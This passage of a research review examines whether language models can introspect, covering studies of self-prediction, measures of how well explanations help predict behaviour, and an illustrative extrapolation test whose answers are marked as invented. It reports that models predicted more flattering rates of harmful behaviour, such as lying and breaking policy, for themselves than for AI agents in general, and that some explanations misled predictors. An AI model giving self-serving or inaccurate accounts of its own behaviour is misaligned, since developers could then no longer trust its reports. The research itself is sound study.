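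These models had not been trained in self-prediction, so the result does not contradict Binder and colleagues' finding that training can produce an advantage. It does show that researchers need to compare a model with a very similar one before attributing such an advantage to introspection. Lindsey interprets the two studies together as evidence that models are better at modelling themselves because they can use their own learned concepts. On this view, models have a kind of privileged access without necessarily being aware of their own processing.

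Later tests also gave conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Training improved the models' predictions, even for prompts from a different source, but each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that models' explanations of their own answers were more informative than other models' explanations of the same answers.

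### Self-reports that describe AI systems in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models' predictions of their own behavior were about themselves. Their nine evaluations included demographic bias, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, lying under pressure and breaking policy. They tested six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries. In each evaluation, they measured how often a model did something under different conditions, such as how often it abandoned correct answers in each academic subject. They then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones.

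| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about "capable AI agents in general" | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, whereas privileged access should have made the self-predictions clearly better. With the exact questions, each model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own past behaviour, the correlation was 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 using the same records. The models were thus much like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, whose explanations matched those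 of observers.

The frontier models did not predict their own results detectably better than the smaller models did, though the data could not rule out a small improvement. On some evaluations, self-knowledge could not help much because the models' results were so similar. On the capability test, for example, models did poorly on the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. But on policy-breaking, about 97% of it was specific to a model, and self-predictions were still poor.

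The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models were given the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On the capability test, where a high rate is good, asking about the model itself raised the prediction. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. A developer who hears "I would not do that" should therefore expect the true rate to be higher than the model predicts.

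Blandfort and Pawar also gave four newer models the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used. The training greatly improved the models' predictions of their answers to single prompts but hardly affected their predictions of how they tend to behave.

| Model | Correct about single answers, before and after training | Correlation for general tendencies, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
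| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8%, 73.6% | 0.18, 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2%, 70.2% | 0.13, 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9%, 64.7% | 0.03, −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2%, 71.4% | 0.02, 0.04 |

Their tentative explanation is that when a model processes a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about its next answer, so training only has to connect that information to what the model says about itself. A tendency across many situations exists only in the weights, which determine how the model handles each situation, and no single computation contains it. Training can then only teach the model to recall the tendency as a fact. The same seems true of a rule for extrapolating a function, since the model may compute each answer without ever representing the whole rule.

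Training a model to predict its own tendencies can also change those tendencies, leaving what it learned out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict how readily they agree with statements, the training changed that readiness by 0.27 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. The trained Llama's self-reports partly described the model before training. On the demographic bias evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41, but about 0.12 of this came from its behaviour becoming more like that of other models. The rest appears to be real self-knowledge, though it did not extend consistently to the other evaluations.

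### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model can predict its own behavior better than an outsider can without introspecting. They set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning the model's report must depend on internal states that can't be inferred from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". They accept that Binder and colleagues' models may meet the first condition. But they argue that self-simulation would not meet the second, because the model would only be doing its ordinary task and using the result. They note that the decision weights reported by Plunkett and colleagues' models may have been stored facts.

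Singh and colleagues tested the first condition by re-examining experiments in which models seemed to report their internal states. In one experiment, a model saw sentences about everyday actions, each with a label calculated from the model's internal activity, and had to predict the labels of new sentences. It did well, but the labels largely matched whether the action was wrong, which any reader could judge. When the researchers constructed labels from the model's activity that no longer matched the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

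In another experiment, a model that can correctly name Paris as the capital of France receives evidence that the capital is Rome. It must then report, on a three-level scale, how strongly its internal activity favours Paris. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the model's stored representations of the words "France" and "Rome", before any processing of the prompt. The classifier was right 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves. The models could therefore have scored this well without access to their internal states, though they may have had it.

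Lindsey's best-known experiment avoids this problem by inserting a pattern that represents a concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether the model notices anything. Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added a comparison in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both detected the internal changes with few false alarms, but they often reported an internal change here too. They could not reliably distinguish the two cases even when a change to the prompt was one of the possible answers. The models may only have noticed that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they do not claim that models are incapable of it.

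Even a report that does depend on an internal state may be easy to produce. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the internal activity of OLMo 3 32B while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activity at the point where it would answer. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, or 11.1%. In the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The information was therefore present long before the model could report it. Even in an untrained network, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. Success at this task may thus require only detecting an obvious trace of the disturbance, and is weak evidence that a model could report something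 less accessible, such as the rule it will use on unfamiliar inputs.

### Reporting a value and using it

A model's report about itself may also come from a different part of its computation than its behaviour does. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B an object's colour and a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. The model could report the colour, and it applied the rule perfectly. They then searched for small components of the model's internal activity that they could replace with the corresponding activity from another example.

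| Component replaced | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| The one that best controls the reported colour | 100% | 0% |
| The one that best controls the recipient | 32% | 100% |

After the first replacement, the model might report that a blue cup was red but still send it to Anna. Someone who knew the sorting rule and believed the report would expect the cup to go to Ben. The reported colour and the choice of recipient were less separate in a second model, Falcon3-3B, where replacing the component for the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time.

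Both models are small, and they reported a fact from the prompt rather than a rule they had learned. The result shows that a model can report a value that it does not use in its reasoning. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the reports and the reasoning differed only when the researchers altered the models' internal activity. The ability to make decisions and the ability to report on them can also develop at different times. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models that learned to make good decisions long before they could report on them faithfully. Faithful reports then appeared abruptly.

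Even reports that draw on a model's internal activity can be less accurate outside the range of cases the model was trained on. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained models to report the activity of individual units in their networks. The maximum length of the training texts varied by model from 16 to 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the test texts were up to 512 tokens long. The reports became less accurate as the texts got longer, but accuracy fell more slowly for models trained on longer texts. A model could therefore have access to its own workings in familiar cases but lose it in unfamiliar ones, where forecasts of its behavior are most needed.

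### Whether a good forecast needs introspection

A forecast only has to match the behaviour, so its source may seem irrelevant. A model that generalizes as most readers would expect can predict itself by reading the examples, and a typical model can use a general theory of how AI systems behave. A stated rule can also become true because the model follows it after writing it down, which may have happened with Beger and colleagues' puzzles. In Blandfort and Pawar's comparison, the best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of 0.53 with the model's own.

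The case for introspection is strongest where these substitutes fail. Nobody can measure other models' average behaviour in a situation that is too expensive or dangerous to set up. The average is also a poor guide to a model that differs from the rest. On one of the policy-breaking evaluations, its correlation with behaviour was −0.09. Only information about the particular model could have helped there, but the correlation for the models' own predictions was just 0.11, even when they saw how each task began. This may be partly because it is hard to forecast a long interaction from its opening.

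The source of a report also affects how much a developer can learn from a successful test of it. If a model's reports come from reading the examples, their accuracy inside the training range is no evidence that they will hold at x = 90, because nothing connects them to the way the model extrapolates. Reports that come from the model simulating its own answers do have that connection. But self-simulation has so far worked for short answers to single prompts, where the developer can just run the prompt. Forecasts would be more useful for long tasks and general rules, where the evidence for privileged access is weakest. If developers cannot run a test in those cases, Blandfort and Pawar recommend showing the model the exact situation and asking what AI agents in general would do. This predicted behaviour about as well as asking the model about itself and was less biased.

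## Measuring whether a stated rule predicts behaviour

An explanation helps an observer only if it improves their predictions. Someone who knows that a model turned down one loan application can often guess what it will do with a similar one without seeing the model's explanation. Researchers therefore ask an observer to predict the model's answers both with and without the explanation, and compare the two scores.

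### Simulatability gain

Simulatability is how well an observer who has a model's explanation can predict its answers to other inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the procedure in symbols. A model receives an input x and gives an answer y and an explanation e. The researchers then change the input to x′, and a predictor P, which may be a person or another language model, guesses the model's new answer. Its two guesses are

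P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′).

The simulatability gain is A₁ − A₀, where A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is its accuracy with it. The predictor is given the original question and answer in both cases, so any difference in accuracy comes from the explanation.

A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain:

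(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose a predictor gets 70 answers out of 100 right without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 9 points and the normalized gain is 9/30, or 30%. A predictor that improves from 90 to 93 gains only 3 points, but its normalized gain is also 30%. The normalized gain is the share of the predictor's original errors that the explanations remove, since 1 − A₀ is its original error rate. It is 100% if they remove every error and negative if they add more than they remove.

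### Explanations of single decisions

Mayne and colleagues measured this gain for 18 models on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets were tables of records, which the researchers turned into short descriptions of a patient, an employee or a bank customer. The model had to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. The seventh dataset contained dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Five language models, four of them among the 18, acted as predictors.

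Every model's explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points depending on the model, and the normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
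| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

The smallest models gave the least informative explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest.

Even with explanations, the predictors were wrong about one time in five. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the models did not always answer the same question in the same way. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always chose a model's most likely answer would achieve a normalized gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 36% and 35% with the explanations. So inconsistency accounts for only a minority of the explanations' shortfall from 100%.

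The gain from the explanations also depends on the predictor. The three weaker predictors gained 11 or 12 points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which could infer more without the explanations, gained about 5. A developer using one of today's best models as a predictor might gain even less.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that the car would continue straight. The label may be too strong for some of the other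 cases, since a predictor can guess wrongly for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

Of the seven datasets, the dilemmas had the lowest normalized gain (6%) and the questions about diabetes had the highest (43%). Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictors worse on the dilemmas, with a normalized gain of −30%.

A sensible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Normalized gains were 28% to 33% with the substitutes and 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access. But the substitutes still provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. A fairer comparison, like Song and colleagues',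 would use substitutes from a nearly identical model.

### How near the test cases were

Mayne and colleagues chose each test case to be close to the original. In the six tables, the two cases differed in at most two features, so at least 11 of a heart patient's 13 features stayed the same. The researchers had also sorted numbers into broad bands, so changing a patient's age might mean moving it from "between 40 and 50" to "between 50 and 60". In the dilemmas, both versions had the same kinds of people but in different numbers.

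The researchers kept test cases close to the original because, for more distant cases, predictions also depend on the model's other beliefs, and errors no longer reflect only on the explanation. The main result is therefore limited to near neighbours of a case the model has just explained. When the researchers allowed up to one, three and then five features to change, the normalized gain for Qwen3-32B fell at each step. All these cases still came from the same tables of ordinary records, unlike an input such as x = 90, which is well beyond anything in the training examples.

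The kind of change matters as well as its size. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) altered yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the versions of each question. The other four replaced a key word with a related one, changed a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", added background facts, or reversed an assumption behind the question.

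Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model used as a predictor by about 30 percentage points, and that of a stronger one by about 15. Part of these gains may have come from the predictors guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker predictor was right on only 40.5% of the questions with added background. This is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, which suggests that it often gave no answer.

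People gained far less. Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict the answers of a "robot", which was actually GPT-4. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A developer who reads a model's explanation may therefore become much more confident about predicting the model but hardly any more accurate. The language models were also poor stand-ins for the volunteers, agreeing with their predictions only about 60% of the time.

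The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it included a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, and was of little use when the new question changed a condition it had not covered. One volunteer read that something was possible "if all conditions align" and could not tell what the robot would conclude once a condition had changed. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After reading that mail carriers' work is less dangerous than some other jobs, one volunteer inferred that the robot would call police work dangerous, although that did not follow from the explanation.

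Explanations of surprising behaviour have been less useful for predicting it. In *Would this change your answer?*, an investigating model searched ordinary conversations for unexpected responses and edited the prompts to find their causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An explanation that attributed the error to the names would have let an observer predict this change. But in general, the explanations two Qwen models gave of their own odd behaviour did not help any of five predictors.

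Training the Qwen models on the investigator's findings helped only the weaker predictors. It made the strong ones less accurate, because the new explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. The researchers suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different. A model that judges heart patients in an ordinary way can explain its judgments with ordinary medical reasoning, but these researchers had selected behaviour that ordinary reasoning did not predict.

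Gains from training also depend on the task. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that a predictor could use to tell how the models would answer related questions. According to *Would this change your answer?*, their method gained 35 points on questions with a planted hint, but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions.

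### Why self-reported tendencies look so much worse

Mayne and colleagues' results still look far better than those of Blandfort and Pawar, who found almost no relation between how models described their own tendencies and what they did. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked the models to do. Mayne and colleagues had a model explain a single decision about a case it could still see, and a predictor then applied the explanation to a similar case. Blandfort and Pawar had a model estimate how often it would do something in each of many situations.

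Suppose a model abandons a correct answer about chemistry because the user claims to be a professor. If the model explains this accurately, an observer could predict that it would keep its answer without that claim, but not how often it gives way on chemistry questions compared with law questions. Those rates depend on its responses to many users and arguments, and the model could explain each response correctly without ever having counted them.

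Mayne and colleagues' predictors also had the advantage of knowing the model's first answer and being able to judge the new case for themselves, so they were right 64% to 75% of the time before they read any explanation. When a model reports its own rates, the report alone has to capture the whole pattern. A question about a stranger's heart also leaves less room for a self-flattering answer than a question about how often the model lies.

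Some of Blandfort and Pawar's other results support this account. When they asked models which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, instead of asking for a rate, the average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22. Comparing two situations is closer to what Mayne and colleagues' predictors did, and it doesn't require the model to state a rate that reflects badly on it.

In both studies, little of the information that helped predict a model's behaviour was specific to that model. After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for how other models behaved, a model's direct self-reports added nothing detectable. Its predictions added a little when it saw the exact test questions, with a remaining correlation of 0.12, though some of that could come from reading the questions well. In Mayne and colleagues' study, models' explanations of themselves were likewise only a few points better for prediction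 than explanations by others. An explanation can therefore help predict a similar case even when most of its content would apply to any capable model.

### A test for extrapolation

None of these experiments has a model state a rule it learned from a limited range and then tests that rule outside the range. The following test, devised for this report as an illustration, would do so. The models' answers in it are invented.

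The researcher starts with the forty-one examples of the upside-down U, which cover doses from 30 to 70. In one conversation, the model sees the examples and states the rule that connects dose and arousal. In other conversations, it sees the same examples and gives the arousal for a new dose. The conversations are separate because stating a rule can change a model's later answers, as Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest, and a model that answered first could adjust its rule to fit its answers.

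Each new dose also needs its own conversation, because when a model lists several values in one reply, each value depends partly on the ones before it. Lei and Cooper compared such lists with values requested one at a time, and found that the lists produced curves that were more coherent but less faithful to the examples. They also found that models could not always describe the trends in their own numerical answers, which is the kind of mismatch this test is meant to detect.

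The model should have the same tools and the same opportunity to reason in every conversation. If it could run code to find the rule but had to answer immediately at x = 90, a mismatch between the rule and the answer might reflect only that difference. With code available throughout, a strong current model would probably find the quadratic and use it, so the researcher would need harder or noisier examples to learn much.

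Next, the researcher turns the stated rule into a program. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for a game in which models tried to discover a hidden rule about three numbers, such as that all are odd. Another language model translated each guessed rule into a Python function, which the researchers ran to find which triples fitted the guess. In the extrapolation test, the translator should see the stated rule but not the examples. Otherwise it could turn "it goes up and then comes down" into the quadratic function by fitting the numbers itself. If a rule is too vague to translate, the researcher should record that it makes no prediction.

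Suppose the model correctly states the quadratic rule but answers 145 at x = 80, 112 at x = 90 and 80 at x = 100. The researcher can compare these answers with the stated rule's predictions and with two forecasts that don't require the model to state a rule.

| Input | Model's answer | Stated rule | Straight line from the edge | Nearest training answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 145 | 135 | 143 | 177 |
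| 90 | 112 | 77 | 110 | 177 |
| 100 | 80 | 2 | 77 | 177 |
| Average error | | 41 | 2 | 64 |

The stated rule's predictions are off by 10, 35 and 78, or about 41 on average. The straight line's predictions are off by about 2, so the line predicts the model's answers far better than the rule the model stated.

The choice of comparison can reverse the verdict. For numerical answers, the counterpart of the normalized gain is

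1 − (average error of the stated rule) / (average error of the comparison forecast).

The stated rule scores 36% when the baseline is the nearest training answer, and that score would look respectable beside Mayne and colleagues' results. It scores about −1,700% when the baseline is the straight line, because its average error is nearly 18 times as large as the line's. A researcher should therefore use the best forecast available without the model's statement as the baseline. That forecast will often be a straight line, given how people and many models extrapolate.

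Two more comparisons help to interpret a good result, one using the target rule and the other using the rule that a second model states after seeing the same examples. The table adds two more invented models and assumes that the second model always states the quadratic. The last four columns give each forecast's average error over the same three inputs.

| What the model says and does | Its stated rule | Straight line | Target rule | Second model's rule |
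|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the quadratic, answers 145, 112 and 80 | 41 | 2 | 41 | 41 |
| States the quadratic, answers 133, 79 and 5 | 3 | 38 | 3 | 3 |
| States a fall of 3.2 per unit past 70, answers 145, 112 and 80 | 0.6 | 2 | 41 | 41 |

The model in the second row usefully forecasts its own behaviour, but any model that can fit a quadratic would have made the same forecast. Only the model in the third row states something that the task itself would not suggest. It gets the target rule wrong but correctly predicts its own behaviour. Even this prediction could come from a general belief that AI systems extend curves in straight lines, so the researcher should also ask another model how a typical AI system would continue the curve. If that forecast is just as good, the third-row model's statement is no evidence of privileged access.

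### Repeating the questions

A model may state a different rule the next time it is asked. Jhaveri and colleagues took 100 rules that Qwen3-8B had stated during their game, returned to the same point in each conversation, and had the model state its rule ten more times. On average, 81.6% of the new statements agreed with the original. The original agreed with most of the new statements in 88 of the 100 cases, so a single statement was usually representative of what the model would say.

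Agreement might be lower in the extrapolation test. Qwen's repeated announcements all followed the same record of earlier guesses and feedback, which probably kept them similar, while the extrapolation test starts from the examples alone. Also, a language model judged whether two announcements agreed, and rules that sound alike can still give different numbers at x = 90. Running each stated rule as a program avoids that problem.

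Suppose the model states its rule ten times and gives the quadratic eight times and the steady fall of 3.2 twice, while its answers remain 145, 112 and 80. The average error over the ten statements is

0.8 × 41.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 33.

This is the error a developer should expect from asking once, though two of the ten statements were almost exactly right. The developer could not have identified those two by taking the majority answer, which is wrong about the model, or by comparing the statements with the target rule, because that comparison would favour the quadratic.

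Researchers also need to ask each question several times, because the spread of the answers determines which test inputs are informative. Past the edge of the training range, the quadratic and the straight line differ by (x − 70)²/12, which is a third of a unit at x = 72, about 8 at 80 and 75 at 100. If the model's answers vary by 5 units either way between conversations, single answers below about x = 78 can't reliably show which forecast is better. Reporting the error separately at each distance is also more informative than reporting one average, which depends heavily on how far out the researcher tested.

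The researcher needs to test many functions of different shapes, because the result from a single curve can mislead. A model that always extends curves in straight lines would make the straight-line forecast look good on every curve, and a model that always states a quadratic would sometimes describe itself correctly by luck. The set should include functions where the formula lies above the straight line and others where it lies below. The researcher should count how often the stated rule beats every other forecast. Linear functions add little, since the formula and the straight-line continuation agree everywhere.

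The same test works for rules that sort inputs into categories. The share of wrong predictions replaces the average error, and the label of the most similar training example can replace the straight line. The test inputs should be ones where plausible rules disagree. For example, a rule that counts parentheses would accept the string "())(" because it has two of each kind, but a rule that checks nesting would reject it.
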